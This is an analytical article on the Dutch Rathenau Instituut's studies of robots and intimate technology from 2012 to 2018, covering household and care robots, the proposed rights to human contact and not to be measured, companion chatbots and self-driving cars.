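# The Rathenau Instituut's robot studies of the 2010s: Intimate Technology, Working on the Robot Society, care robots and self-driving cars

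## The institute and its first study of robots outside the factory

The Rathenau Instituut is a Dutch public institute that studies how science and technology affect society and informs the Dutch parliament about it. Between 2012 and 2018 it published a series of studies on robots and smart machines in the home, in care, on the road and at work. When the series began, the best-selling household robot was a vacuum cleaner, Google was testing a self-driving car, and the United States was flying armed drones over Afghanistan. The authors took positions in three disputes: how close technology should come to people, whether people should hand care and driving to machines, and whether smart machines destroy jobs.

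The institute grew out of an earlier worry about automation. In 1979 a government committee considered whether the microchip would bring mass unemployment or new economic opportunities. Its chairman was the physicist G.W. Rathenau, who had been a professor in Amsterdam and director of the Philips physics laboratory in Eindhoven. According to the Rathenau Instituut's *How do we determine our research themes?*, the committee recommended continuously monitoring what all new technology means for society. It also wanted citizens to join the discussion, and the institute's *A lot can change in 35 years* ranks this among the committee's most important advice. Heated disputes over nuclear energy and artificial reproduction added urgency, and in 1986 the Minister of Education and Science founded the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA). In June 1994 NOTA was renamed the Rathenau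 Instituut after the committee's chairman.

In the Rathenau Instituut's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), its director and chair recall that cabinet and parliament gave the institute the task of supporting and enriching democratic debate and decisions about technology. According to the institute's *Who we are*, it has a staff of about 60 and its parent organisation is the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the institute's own board sets its programme of work.

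Technology assessment is research on the social effects of a technology that aims to inform parliament and the public while the choices are still open. The institute's researchers read the technical and ethical literature, interview engineers and users, hold citizens' panels, and summarize the results in short messages for politicians. Parliament sometimes requests a study, as in 2025, when the lower house's committee on digital affairs asked whether recommendation algorithms could help someone meddle in elections. Such research is good at finding rules that no longer fit and at laying out who disagrees about what. It can seldom measure the effects of machines that hardly anyone owns yet, as was the case with most of the robots in question in 2012.

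Rinie van Est, the author who links the series, trained as a physicist and a political scientist and worked at the institute as research coordinator and "trendcatcher". His most frequent co-author on robots, Lambèr Royakkers, taught the ethics of technology at Eindhoven University of Technology and had also taught military ethics at the Netherlands Defence Academy. Floortje Daemen, a researcher at the institute, was the third main author of the first book, and Linda Kool edited the later report on jobs with van Est. The main works differ a good deal in kind:

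- 2012: *Overal robots* ("Robots everywhere"), by Royakkers, Daemen and van Est, a Dutch book that surveys the literature and adds six interviews.
- 2014: *Intimate Technology*, an essay by van Est. It offers an argument with examples and no new data.
- 2015: *A Literature Review on New Robotics*, by Royakkers and van Est, an article in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* that condenses and updates the 2012 book.
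- 2015: *Just Ordinary Robots*, an academic book in English by the same two authors, which they also cite as a work of 2016.
- 2015: *Working on the Robot Society*, a report on employment that parliament commissioned.
- 2016: *Robotisation as Rationalisation*, by van Est and Royakkers, a five-page essay that draws on *Just Ordinary Robots*.

### From the bedroom to the battlefield

*Overal robots* concluded a project that had started in January 2008 and that Martijntje Smits led until September 2011. Its subtitle translates as "Automation from love to death". The book covers robots in five domains, in order of their distance from the reader's bed: the home, care, traffic, the police and the army. The English version, *Just Ordinary Robots*, changed the subtitle to "Automation from love to war" and replaced the police robot with drones in the city.

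The researchers asked three questions about each domain: what the robots can do now and will be able to do in the medium and long term, which social and ethical issues experts expect them to raise, and which of these issues call for regulation or a place on the political agenda.

The study did not cover factory robots. Royakkers and colleagues noted that these robots had raised fears of mass unemployment in the 1970s, but that the unemployment never came. They added that industrial automation had "strangely enough" dropped out of politics while it carried on at full speed. The 2015 jobs report returned to that subject.

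Royakkers and van Est explained their choice of literature only briefly, writing that they had looked for "the most relevant articles" on the robots in each domain and the related ethics. The article has no methods section and gives no search terms or rules for excluding studies. Its 111 references mix peer-reviewed ethics with newspaper stories, company blogs and forecasts by armies and research institutes. The article is therefore useful for learning which arguments were circulating around 2012, as selected by two people who knew the field, but not for judging how much evidence supports each one.

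Royakkers and colleagues also had to decide what to call a robot. The International Federation of Robotics' working definition of a "service robot" was a machine that performs services useful to human well-being outside manufacturing. The researchers sensibly rejected this definition because it assumes the usefulness they wanted to investigate. They used the term "new robotics" for intelligent, usually networked machines that act physically and with some autonomy in complex, more or less unstructured surroundings where people are going about their lives. A robot in a living room or a street has to sense what is around it and decide what to do, whereas a factory robot repeats a programmed movement behind a fence, among trained staff.

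Much of the study's argument depends on robots being networked. A military drone needs signals from four navigation satellites to determine its position, and Cleverbot, a chat program of the time, built its answers from what people had earlier written online. The study traces the popular image of the robot as a self-sufficient creature to the futurism of the 1950s and 1960s. It describes robotics as giving the internet "senses and hands and feet", so robots also bring the internet's privacy and security problems with them. A machine that responds to your mood must measure your face and may store the result, and anyone who breaks into the network may gain control of the robot's movements.

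### Two ambitions and a doubt

Royakkers and van Est saw two long-term engineering ambitions behind new robotics. One is to build machines that can move and act on their own in unstructured places, and the other is to build machines that behave socially and make moral decisions. They called the belief that this will be possible within a few decades "strong AI" and wrote, "It is highly doubtful that this will indeed happen."

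Their other forecasts show that they mainly doubted the second ambition, a machine with social and moral competence, although the sentence, read strictly, could cover both. They thought it "not unlikely" that self-driving cars would gradually become common around 2030, and they took seriously the US Air Force's expectation of autonomous combat aircraft by about 2050.

The meaning of "strong AI" also shifts in the 2012 book. In the opening chapter it is the thesis that machines can think, reason and feel as people do and will eventually surpass them, while "weak AI" means machines that perform particular intelligent tasks to assist people. By the last chapter, strong AI has become a claim about when machines will reach that level. The difference matters because most of the book's evidence is about timing. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted a computer chess champion within ten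 years, but it took almost forty. In 1964 the engineer Meredith Thring thought that a robot able to do most of the housework could be developed in ten years for five million dollars. Nearly half a century later, each household robot on sale could do only one job.

The Roomba vacuum cleaner had sold more than six million units by 2012, but the institute's study cited an estimate of one robot sold for every 40 to 400 ordinary vacuum cleaners. In a study by Ja-Young Sung and colleagues, nearly all owners had adapted their homes to the machine by hiding cables, moving furniture and getting rid of deep-pile carpet. Researchers call this "roombarization". A laboratory robot at Berkeley took 25 minutes to fold a towel.

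Royakkers and van Est went further and said that automating housework runs into "fundamental limitations". They gave the example of tidying a room, where nobody can state in advance what counts as a good result. A Lego brick goes back in its box, but a receipt on the floor may be rubbish or the only proof of a guarantee. They argued that such choices take common sense and that no fixed algorithm exists for them.

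This is the weakest step in the case. A machine that learns does not need a fixed algorithm for each choice, and the study itself describes such a machine. Researchers in Delft tried to teach a two-legged robot called Leo to walk using rewards and penalties. When they penalised falls, Leo learned to avoid falling, for instance by putting a leg behind its neck. When they rewarded walking, it developed various odd gaits. Leo began to walk like a person only when the researchers also rewarded low energy use, and nobody had written down the rules of walking. The failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust predicted dates, but they do not establish a limit in principle.

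Royakkers and colleagues doubted the idea of the humanlike robot but discussed it at length because it dominated the media and helped to win public research funds, in Japan for care and in the United States for the army. They expected something more modest for the next decade or two, and described it with three military terms. With a "man in the loop", a person controls the system; with a "man on the loop", the system increasingly advises the person on what to do; and with a "man out of the loop", the system acts alone. Cars and weapons were moving from the first stage to the second, and the third was foreseeable. Care was only beginning to reach the first.

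The engineers in the book were more hopeful, though their hopes were more modest than the phrase "strong AI" suggests. Pieter Jonker, professor of vision-based robotics in Delft, expected a rolling companion that was clever but not strong within ten years, and efficient walking bodies about a decade later. He thought robots might learn to respond properly to emotions before anyone made their bodies safe, nearly the reverse of the book's prediction. He also did not share the institute's fear that people surrounded by robots would end up isolated. In *Rise of the sexbots*, an article in the Delft university magazine Delta, he compared robots to books and programming, which had absorbed him for days until he realised he should go out and see people.

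In 2002 a football-playing robot nearly kicked a small girl because her dress was the colour of the ball. Tijn van der Zant, who directed a robotics laboratory in Groningen, had concluded from the incident that the field was wrong to start with complex behaviour in a simplified setting. He helped to set up a yearly contest in which robots do simple things in realistic rooms. He also estimated that a household robot would cost about ten euros an hour if it cost half a million euros, lasted ten years and worked 100 hours a week, travelling by itself from client to client. He thought this was thirty or forty years away.

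The sharpest opposing view on moral machines that Royakkers and van Est discuss comes from Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who argued that autonomous weapons, which do not take revenge, could one day make better ethical decisions than soldiers. Royakkers and van Est cited a US Army survey from Iraq in which a third of soldiers would allow torture to save a comrade and one in ten admitted to abusing civilians. But they answered that telling a fighter from a bystander often takes empathy and a grasp of the situation, which they did not expect of robots in the coming decade. They also warned that an operator with a built-in ethical adviser may stop feeling responsible, a concern that, unlike the first, would remain however much the technology improved.

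Their broader position was that "even if a robot can do something better than a human can", it may be better for the human to go on doing it less well. Their example was the Last Post, which buglers play every day in Ypres for the dead of the First World War. A trumpet-playing robot already existed, but they thought using it there would be a disgrace.

Van Est and Royakkers accepted replacing people with robots in some cases. In Qatar, robots took over from child jockeys, some as young as four, in camel races, and they thought there might even be a moral duty to use robots in such cases. They treated robots as the last stage of what the sociologist Max Weber called rationalisation. Car makers first broke a craft into simple steps, then mechanised the steps, and only then brought in robots. Van Est and Royakkers thought people had to decide how far to let the same happen to care, friendship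 and sex. They considered human control over intelligent machines a serious issue, but advised readers not to worry "too much about the end of the human race".

### What the institute asked of politicians

The Rathenau Instituut's *Robotrevolutie vraagt om actie* ("Robot revolution calls for action", 2012), a short message to politicians and policymakers, accompanied the book. The institute wanted them to put legislation and liability rules in order and to work out which tasks the Netherlands would give to robots. It asked the government to pursue an international ban on autonomous armed robots. It also urged policymakers to consider compulsory driver-support systems, such as one that holds a car to the speed limit, and to think early about the tasks, skills and privacy questions that care robots would bring.

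The request about liability arose because robots in public places had nothing comparable to the compulsory insurance, yearly inspections and product standards that applied to cars. Van der Zant had tried to insure his experiments and had even approached Lloyd's in London, where one week's cover would have cost a third of the robot's price. Insurers had no past claims from which to calculate premiums. Royakkers and colleagues therefore proposed an experimental zone, modelled on the one in Tsukuba, Japan, where the state would guarantee various risks while engineers and regulators developed safety standards. Jonker saw less need for a new approach and would treat a robot like a dog: the owner pays first, a previous owner may be to blame for a bad upbringing, and the manufacturer is liable for defects.

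The institute argued for the ban on the grounds that the laws of war require that someone can be held responsible for an unlawful death, and a robot cannot be. Marcial Hernandez, a member of parliament and former army officer interviewed for the study, agreed that a human should keep final responsibility, but could imagine an exception for places where nobody should be, such as the waters around an oil platform. He wanted the army to buy the systems first and debate the limits of their use afterwards.

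The authors feared that order of events. The Dutch defence ministry already worked by the principle "robots, unless", but nobody had specified the exceptions. By 2012, they wrote, the debate on military robots had come so late that little remained open except full autonomy. They wanted the discussion about robots in homes, in care and on the roads to start sooner.

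## How close technology should come: Intimate Technology

Most of the robots in the 2012 book were still in laboratories, but people already carried smartphones. In *Intimate technology*, Van Est, Rerimassie and colleagues (2014) widened the subject from robots to any technology that comes close to people's bodies, relationships and behaviour. They thought technology was coming closer so fast that it could be called a revolution, and they asked how close people should let it come.

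The essay concluded a project that the institute had begun in 2011 for its 25th anniversary, when it invited experts to write a personal blog post about a technology of their choice. Van Est, the lead author, drew on those posts, on interviews by the journalist Gaston Dorren and on earlier studies by the institute, but took no measurements himself. His examples usually show that a device exists or that somebody worries about it, but seldom how many people use it or how it affects them. He also made up one of the devices, a smart camera in an early chapter that can tell from a woman's face whether she is fertile. In the epilogue he apologises for this "blatant lie" and explains that he wanted readers to realise that men can sense such things unaided. The invention makes his other examples somewhat harder to trust.

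### In us, between us, about us, just like us

Van Est calls a technology intimate if it sits in us or between us, gathers knowledge about us, or behaves like us.

The cochlear implant, an electronic device that gives deaf people some hearing, is an example of technology in us. Ottolien Tilanus, whom Dorren interviewed when she was 18, received hers at age two. She can follow a conversation with one person, helped by lip-reading, but group discussions remain difficult. Her first language is Dutch Sign Language, and she still calls herself deaf. She fears that implants could push sign language aside, as experts did at a conference in Milan in 1880, when they decided to abolish it. Van Est writes that technology in the body becomes part of a person's identity, but Tilanus's account suggests that this conclusion is too hasty.

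Facebook is a technology between us. The writer Hans Schnitzler recalled an Englishwoman who told her thousand Facebook friends that she had taken an overdose, and none of them acted to prevent her death. He suggested that disillusion with those friendships may have driven her to suicide, but the essay offers no evidence for this. More positively, the essay reports that almost a quarter of Dutch people aged 16 to 35 were dating online, and that one relationship in ten had started that way.

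FaceReader gathers knowledge about us by inferring emotions from facial expressions. The advertising psychologist Ricardo van der Valk used a version of it to test an anti-smoking film. Smokers who watched the film said they appreciated it, but the software registered anger, sadness and disgust. Van der Valk trusted the software's results because people tend to give socially desirable answers, and he no longer thought it necessary to talk to viewers afterwards. He offered no independent check that the software was right. Even he thought using it in job interviews went too far.

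The essay gives Anna, a chatbot that answered Ikea's customers, as an example of technology just like us. In 2014 Anna handled small talk surprisingly well, but people could still tell it was a robot.

The authors attribute this wave of devices to NBIC convergence, in which nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science advance one another. Engineers need powerful computers to make structures on the scale of a millionth of a millimetre, and such structures helped make computers powerful. Nanotechnology and information technology also give biologists and brain researchers instruments such as DNA chips and MRI scanners. Their findings then inspire engineers, as with neural networks. According to *From Bio to NBIC convergence* (van Est, Stemerding and colleagues, 2014), the idea drew wide attention after a workshop that the American National Science Foundation organised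 in 2001.

The convergence produces two broad trends. In the first, "biology becomes technology": people treat living things as something they can make and adjust. Surgeons, for example, place electrodes in the brain to suppress the tremor of Parkinson's disease. In the second, "technology becomes biology", and machines take on lifelike or human traits. One example, which involves no biology, is a French cash machine that recognises a Dutch bank card and switches to Dutch.

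Van Est and colleagues derive three trends in human life from the two movements. People increasingly see themselves as machines that they can repair and improve. Engineers try to make machines social, emotional and perhaps even moral. And people deal with one another differently because they do so through machines.

The first trend can become strange, as it did for a Parkinson's patient with a brain electrode. He was euphoric while the device was on, began an affair with a married woman, and bought houses and cars with money he did not have. When it was off, he saw what he had done and regretted it. He finally chose to keep it on, but only inside a nursing home. Convergence explains a case like this well, but it explains Facebook and online profiling much less, since these needed cheap computing and a way to make money from attention, and hardly any biotechnology.

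### People as raw material

The political part of the essay begins by comparing the information revolution with the Industrial Revolution. Industry took raw materials such as oil and iron ore from nature, while the information revolution takes them from people's bodies, minds and social lives, so that "we ourselves" have become its main raw material. Hundreds of thousands of runners, for example, sent Nike data from sensors in their shoes and received training advice in return. They could still look at their data, but they no longer owned it. The essay also cites a remark by Mark Zuckerberg about putting the whole social experience of college online, but this is weaker support because it comes from a feature film about him.

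Industrial workers had to fight for protection against exploitation, and more than 150 years passed before people took environmental damage seriously. Van Est and colleagues drew on this comparison to argue that the debate about intimate technology should start sooner. They feared that scientists, companies and the military would otherwise settle the matter among themselves. They also pointed out that governments already required extensive tests of medicines and chips under the skin, but left computer glasses to the market as one more gadget.

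The pollution analogy explains well why rules come late, but it is less useful for identifying the harm. A polluted river gains nothing from the factory, whereas the runner gets training advice and may consider the exchange fair.

For each of the three trends the authors have a demand. People who merge with technology should become "human cyborgs", machines between people should serve human contact, and people should put human-like machines to humane use. The authors never define "human" or "humane", and what they mean emerges mostly from cases:

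- A device that measures stress can help an employee prove that the boss has overloaded her. It can also help the boss squeeze out as much work as she can just bear.
- Some Japanese parents have a system that continuously tracks their child in the neighbourhood. It buys them peace of mind, but the child loses some of the freedom it needs to become independent.
- Software can blend a speaker's face with the listener's, which makes the speaker more persuasive without the listener noticing. Here the authors ask for openness and informed consent.

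They also say that people should not hand killing, marriage, love, or care for children and the sick to machines at all. For everything else, van Est advises a middle course between becoming a cyborg and what the philosopher Derix calls "rewilding humans". Van Est's examples of rewilding include friends in a pub who stack their phones on the table, and the first to pick one up buys a round.

### Objections from two directions

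Transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human limits, find all this too cautious. They believe everyone has a full right to alter their own body and mind. When opponents fear for the "human essence", transhumanists answer that no such thing exists. Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist, wears a device on and in his head that turns colours into sound, including infrared and ultraviolet, which people can't naturally see. In 2010 he founded an organisation to encourage people to become cyborgs and to defend cyborgs' rights.

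Van Est and colleagues reply that such choices are rarely purely individual. Cyclists took drugs in a sporting culture that expected it, and many Dutch people feared that employers would one day require concentration pills, or that they themselves would fall behind colleagues who took them. This serious point supports a ban on coercion and perhaps fair access to the technology, but it gives no reason to stop Harbisson, whom nobody coerced.

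In his blog post, the ethicist Jan Vorstenbosch argued that "intimate technology" is a contradiction in terms, because intimacy is a feeling of trust and connection between people, while technology consists of lifeless devices held together with screws and bolts. Van Est answered that the boundaries between the two concepts are shifting, and that it is no longer nonsense to ask whether a machine could be a romantic partner.

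That answer shows only that people have begun to use the word differently. Someone may feel close to a machine that isn't close to anyone. The essay uses "intimate" in two senses. An implant or a profile is intimate because it is near the body or contains private knowledge, while a friend is intimate because the trust is mutual. Vorstenbosch's objection applies mainly to the second sense. Van Est comes close to Vorstenbosch's view when he predicts that leaving love and care to machines would lead to loneliness.

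### From The Hague to Strasbourg

The Rathenau Instituut turned the essay into a message to Dutch politicians the same year, *Struggle for our intimacy* (2014). The institute asked for a policy across all ministries and for a state commission, like the one that had advised on the internet in 1999, to examine what intimate technology meant for fundamental rights. It wanted the government to promote "technological citizenship", citizens' ability to join the discussion about how technology influences their bodies and private lives. It also wanted the Netherlands to reconsider ratifying the 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, which the country had only signed, and to put the subject on the European agenda.

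There is little sign of the commission. The Rathenau Instituut's *Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel?* ("How many pixels is a hug?", 2026) sketches two decades of digital policy without mentioning one, and again calls for technological citizenship. It does credit the government with public campaigns about cybercrime and a guideline on healthy screen use for children.

Efforts at the European level went further, partly because the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, had already invited the institute in the summer of 2013 to survey new technologies for its bioethics committee. In 2015 members of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, who are national parliamentarians, called for a debate, and the Assembly appointed the French politician Jean-Yves Le Déaut to write a report. The idea was that principles of the biomedicine convention, such as informed consent,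 might also apply outside medicine. The Assembly asked the institute for a background study.

In *Human rights in the robot age*, van Est, Gerritsen and Kool (2017) proposed two new human rights: the right not to be measured, analysed or coached, and the right to meaningful human contact. The first had appeared in the 2014 essay, in a list of things a wise society would protect. The proposal was tentative. In their recommendations, van Est and colleagues asked the Council of Europe to clarify how far the right to privacy already implies the first right, and how far respect for family life should include the second.

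On 28 April 2017 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe unanimously adopted a recommendation, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*, that took up both rights but worded them differently. It proposed guidelines on recognising new rights. People should be able to refuse profiling, location tracking, and manipulation or influence by a "coach". Elderly and disabled people who receive care should be able to choose contact with a human being rather than a robot.

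Both changes narrowed the idea. A right to refuse profiling helps only people who know they are being profiled, whereas a right not to be measured would place the burden on whoever does the measuring. The right to human contact, which everyone might have claimed, became a choice within care. This version leaves out lonely adults who talk to chatbots at home, but it is easier to enforce because a care home can send a nurse, while it is unclear what a state would owe a lonely adult.

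The recommendation was a non-binding request to the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, so it did not create either right. The politician Boriss Cilevičs, who gave a second opinion on Le Déaut's report, praised it but warned that it was "not easy" to provide a legal view of its questions.

### Chatbots as friends

The 2014 essay quoted the chess player David Levy's prediction that marriages between people and robots would be normal by 2050, and raised the question of whether this was really conceivable. In their 2015 review, Royakkers and van Est thought it highly doubtful that machines would behave socially within a few decades. By 2026, according to the Rathenau Instituut, some people preferred to share their deepest thoughts with a chatbot rather than their best friend, and others wanted to marry a digital partner. Apps such as Replika offered friendship or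 romance, and other services imitated the dead.

The forecast about conversation was wrong by decades. The institute had looked for social skill in robots, but it arrived in software without a body. Pieter Jonker, the Delft professor in the 2012 book, came closer when he guessed that machines might respond properly to emotions before anyone made their bodies safe. The essay was also more accurate than the review because it had included chatbots and digital coaches from the start.

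The concern in *Intimate Technology* about personal data as raw material has also held up. The institute cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation investigation, which found that romantic chatbots placed more than 2,600 trackers on average. Designers sometimes make the chatbots agree constantly with users to seem empathetic, and users become attached. In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority drew attention to the mental health risks of companion and therapy apps, some of which fail to recognise when a user is in crisis. The authority also enforces privacy law, but it had not yet investigated how much data the chatbots collect.

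For the 2026 report, the institute organised conversations in four provinces at the request of the Ministry of the Interior. Two citizens' panels, in Groningen and Rotterdam, each brought 48 people together for a day. The institute also held fourteen shorter sessions in places such as schools, libraries and a church, some with people who have a mild intellectual disability. Participants first named what they valued in their relationships. They then looked at existing, emerging and imagined technologies, reconsidered their values, and discussed what future they wanted and who should bring it about.

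They were most comfortable with technology that connects people. Some hoped to visit friends as a hologram once they could no longer get around, though most preferred to meet in person. Location sharing divided them. A mother liked to see that her daughter was on her way home, but one pupil had found out through it that her three best friends were together without her.

Participants were more hesitant about machines that help people practise or cope. One film showed a young woman with autism learning to read facial expressions in virtual reality while a therapist sat beside her. A pupil who watched it asked why the therapist did not teach her himself. Participants would accept a chatbot as a therapist only temporarily and under professional supervision. They also wanted to decide, while still alive, whether anyone could simulate them after their death.

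The idea of a machine as a friend or lover disturbed participants most. After imagining a chatbot as a friend, those who had named harmony as a value in friendship explained that real harmony includes contradiction. One asked of a digital lover, "Is it your partner, or is it a product?" They had not read Vorstenbosch, but they shared his objection that the machine cannot return what it receives. Many at first thought that such companions might suit lonely people, but after talking for longer they concluded that the companions would treat only the symptom and in time make the loneliness worse.

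The participants' views are good evidence of what troubles people once they have thought about the subject together, but poor evidence of how AI companions affect their users. The organisers showed promotional films and posters with provocative statements, and they aimed to collect a range of views, not to measure how common each one was. Most participants could not picture themselves befriending a chatbot soon. One who already relied on ChatGPT said she asked it for advice when her relationship was going badly, because she had few people to discuss such things with. The report nevertheless goes from participants' fears to stating flatly that artificial intimacy damages the core of what makes us human.

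Their advice has three parts. The government should keep working on humane design, with clearer rules on intimate data and simulations of the dead, and stronger supervision. It should also address what makes digital companions attractive, such as loneliness and pressure to perform. The third and boldest proposal is to limit the sale of intimate relationships on the ground of human dignity. The law already forbids trade in the human body even when the seller agrees, and this proposal would give love, friendship and mourning similar protection.

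The proposal raises a milder form of the transhumanists' question, since it could stop adults from buying something they want. It leaves politicians to draw the line, but suggests drawing it at systems where the relationship with the machine is the goal. That will be hard, as the proposal's own example shows. The makers of Friend, a talking pendant, first advertised it as a companion that gives advice on dealing with other people, and later as a friend that is always there.

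## Whether to hand care and driving to machines

In their 2014 essay, van Est and colleagues asked whether people could leave care to machines. In the 2015 review, Royakkers and van Est accepted robots in care under certain conditions but doubted that the machines would deliver what their developers promised.

### Care robots and the shortage of staff

The developers' case for care robots starts from ageing populations. Royakkers and van Est quote a European Commission projection that the share of people aged 65 and over will rise from 17% in 2010 to 30% in 2060. More people will then need care, and fewer people of working age will be there to give it. Developers hoped that robots would help old people with daily tasks, monitor their health and keep them company, so that carers would have less to do and old people could live at home for longer.

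According to Royakkers and van Est, the claim that robots can solve staff shortages "has no basis in hard evidence". In their view, a care robot mostly shifts work from one task to another. A nurse with a lifting robot has to know how to steer it and foresee when it might fail. A nurse who cares for people remotely has to diagnose and reassure them through a screen and teach them to use the equipment. Patients also get new tasks, such as sending their own measurements to a doctor.

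The developers had not proved that robots save labour. But the claim that robots shift work also needs evidence, and the review cites only a couple of earlier works for it. Robots could also do both. If a lifting robot lets one nurse do a job that used to take two, it changes the job and saves labour. Settling the question would require counting staff hours before and after the robot arrives, and the review contains no such count.

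Royakkers and van Est thought care robots might not spread widely within ten years, by 2025. They expected home automation to come first, with sensors that monitor people, screens for talking to a nurse, and devices that send blood sugar levels or heart readings to the hospital. Such equipment was already spreading, and care was moving out of institutions. Robots still had technical problems and were not yet worth their price, and long-term care providers found it hard to pay for years of development.

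One of the review's examples supports this order of events. Kompai, a French robot on wheels, could understand spoken commands, play music, make a shopping list and connect a resident with a doctor by video. It had no arms, and apart from driving around the house and returning to its charger, it did little that a screen on the wall could not do. The Japanese robot RIBA II could lift people, but it worked alongside a human carer. Still, the prediction "may not widely enter the field of care" is hard to judge, because the review gives no number of robots that would count as wide use.

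Asscher, the Dutch minister of social affairs and employment, was more hopeful in *A Future in Robotics*, a speech he gave in Groningen in October 2016. He pointed out that 341,000 people over 80 lived alone in the Netherlands and that there would be 750,000 by 2040. He thought robots were necessary to help them stay independent. His examples from hospitals were a robot that lifts patients and reduces the strain on nurses' backs, robots used in surgery, and machines that clean beds. He said these machines support staff and give nurses more time to socialize with patients.

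This is a better case than the one the review attacked. Asscher relied mostly on machines that each did one job, and he agreed with the review that staff would need new training. But he also expected the time savings to reduce costs, and a hospital can use each saved hour only once. The hospital, not the robot, decides whether to cut the nurse's hours, give her more patients, or let her sit down with the ones she has.

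### Human contact and a robot seal

Some ethicists objected to care robots even if the robots worked. In 2006 Robert and Linda Sparrow called it unethical to use such robots for old people, because robots cannot give the care, companionship or affection that people need, and because leaving old people to them shows a deep lack of respect. Sharkey and Sharkey feared that people would come to feel like objects if machines fed and lifted them.

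Royakkers and van Est shared the worry but did not conclude that care homes should keep robots out. Some people may prefer a machine that helps them shower or use the toilet, since it makes them less dependent on others. The more control they have over the robot, the less likely they are to feel like objects, so it matters who chooses. Royakkers and van Est also asked how many minutes of real human contact a day a person in care is entitled to. They gave no number, but van Est later took the question further with the proposed right to meaningful human contact.

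If sensors arrive before robots, privacy becomes a problem before dignity. A sensor that detects a fall can also record when somebody gets up at night. The review discusses who sees such data, how long they keep it, and whether it is right to monitor people with dementia who do not know about the equipment. It cites Borenstein and Pearson, who argued that control over the data makes a person more autonomous. That is sensible advice for most people, but it fails for people with advanced dementia, who can't exercise such control and for whom the privacy problem is worst.

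The objection about deception mainly concerns robot pets. In May 2011, the Westfries hospital in Hoorn moved a Paro, a robot shaped like a fluffy white seal, from its children's department to its geriatric department. The activities counsellor Marianne van Vechgel said in an interview in *Intimate Technology* that she did not press it on patients or pretend that it was alive, and that she had only once met someone who took it for a real animal. Patients usually stroked it and then began to talk to her, often about a pet they had once owned. When she first put it on the living-room table, people started telling stories about their childhood toys.

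Van Vechgel understood that relatives might be embarrassed to see a parent with what looked like a furry doll. She would still have given one to her own mother, because she saw patients relax and feel safer. She also thought it was important to stay with the patient, and said a robot cannot replace a human in care.

Used like this, Paro saves no staff time, because the counsellor has to be present. It led to more conversation between people, whereas critics had expected less. The counsellor's experience is weaker evidence about deception, because her patients did not have severe dementia, and the critics worry most about people who do. She also had no comparison with an ordinary soft toy or with visits without a toy. Because patients stayed only briefly, she could not see whether they would lose interest once the novelty wore off, as the Sparrows predicted.

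### Two kinds of self-driving car

The institute worried more about which kind of self-driving car would prevail than about whether the cars would work. In *Converging roads*, Timmer, Pel and colleagues (2015) drew on interviews with experts in Dutch transport, the literature and a workshop with policymakers. They did not estimate traffic effects themselves. They built on a 2014 Dutch study, *Tem de robotauto* ("Tame the robot car").

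A robot car has its intelligence on board and needs no special road infrastructure. It finds its way with cameras, radar, a laser rangefinder, satellite positioning and detailed digital maps. Google wanted to switch to fully automatic driving all at once, and was building prototypes without a steering wheel or pedals for short city trips at up to 40 kilometres an hour.

A cooperative car exchanges data with other cars and with roadside equipment. It takes over the driving gradually, starting on motorways. This design suited the Netherlands, which had spent decades putting detection loops, cameras and electronic signs on its crowded roads.

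The difference matters most for convoys, in which cars drive close behind one another. At 100 kilometres an hour, a human driver who takes one second to react when the car in front brakes will travel about 28 metres in that time. A robot car may react faster, but it also needs a safety margin because its sensors still have to detect that the car ahead is slowing down. Cooperative cars can signal to one another that they are braking, so the whole convoy slows down together and the gaps can be smaller. More cars then fit on the road, traffic flows better, and the cars use less fuel because they meet less air resistance.

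Timmer and colleagues therefore expected robot cars to do less for congestion and emissions than cooperative cars. Their argument about convoys is sound, but it doesn't compare robot cars with today's human drivers. Royakkers and van Est wrote that machines react much faster than people, so robot cars might still improve traffic somewhat. They also noted that little research existed on the safety and side effects of cooperative systems. A convoy also needs several equipped cars in the same place, which would be rare at first.

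The best argument for the robot car is that a manufacturer can build it without waiting for anyone. Timmer and colleagues pointed out that roadside equipment is of little use until cars can communicate with it, and that carmakers have little reason to install the communication until the roads are ready, so each side may wait for the other. Different makes also need a common technical language, and countries with large car industries have the most influence over it. Google thought communication could come later. A connection also gives hackers a way into the car, and the 2015 review cites American researchers who had taken full control of one.

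The institute wanted to combine cooperative cars with robot cars. Robot technology would make cooperative cars more effective, and communication would let robot cars join convoys and receive warnings about ice, mist or obstacles. The advice also served Dutch industry, which supplied car parts, traffic systems and navigation devices but had no large carmaker. The Rathenau Instituut's *Tem de robotauto* (2014), a message to politicians about the Dutch study, asked for legal requirements on communication between vehicles. The institute's English summary (2014) also asked the government to impose conditions, but left out the word "legislation". *Converging roads* added that tax measures could help, since buyers will pay for their own comfort and safety but will hardly pay to shorten queues for everyone else.

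### What a car knows about its driver

Both designs collect data. Smart cars can record where they are, how hard the driver brakes, how many people are on board and whether they wear seat belts. Timmer and colleagues quoted a privacy policy in which Hyundai claimed ownership of any data that did not identify the customer. They also mentioned a San Francisco company that wanted to show drivers personalised advertisements, such as one for an energy drink after 100 kilometres.

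In 2011 it came out that the navigation company TomTom had sold anonymised data on driving speeds, which the Dutch police used to decide where to put speed cameras. The sale was legal and the terms of use covered it, but many customers were angry. Timmer and colleagues concluded that the law no longer matched people's sense of what is acceptable. Anonymising the data did not help much, because the drivers objected to the police using it to place speed cameras.

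The institute asked for clear rules on privacy and on the ownership and reuse of data, including reuse by the police. It did not say who should own the data or whether the police should have them, which was cautious for a study that took a firm position on how cars should communicate. It also wanted citizens and civil-society organisations to take part, since they had played almost no role until then.

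### What drove on the roads by 2026

The Dutch government began to act before the institute published its advice. Minister Melanie Schultz van Haegen took a demonstration ride in a self-driving car in late 2013. In June 2014 she told parliament that she would allow tests and make the law more flexible, citing California as one example. Timmer and colleagues welcomed the interest but warned that policy did not distinguish clearly enough between robot cars, which California's rules had helped, and cooperative cars, on which several of the Dutch goals depended.

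By September 2026 the Netherlands was one of 22 countries preparing large cross-border test areas for autonomous vehicles, according to Transport Online's *Nederland en 21 andere landen bereiden grensoverschrijdende inzet autonome voertuigen voor* (2026). On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority RDW provisionally approved Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026).

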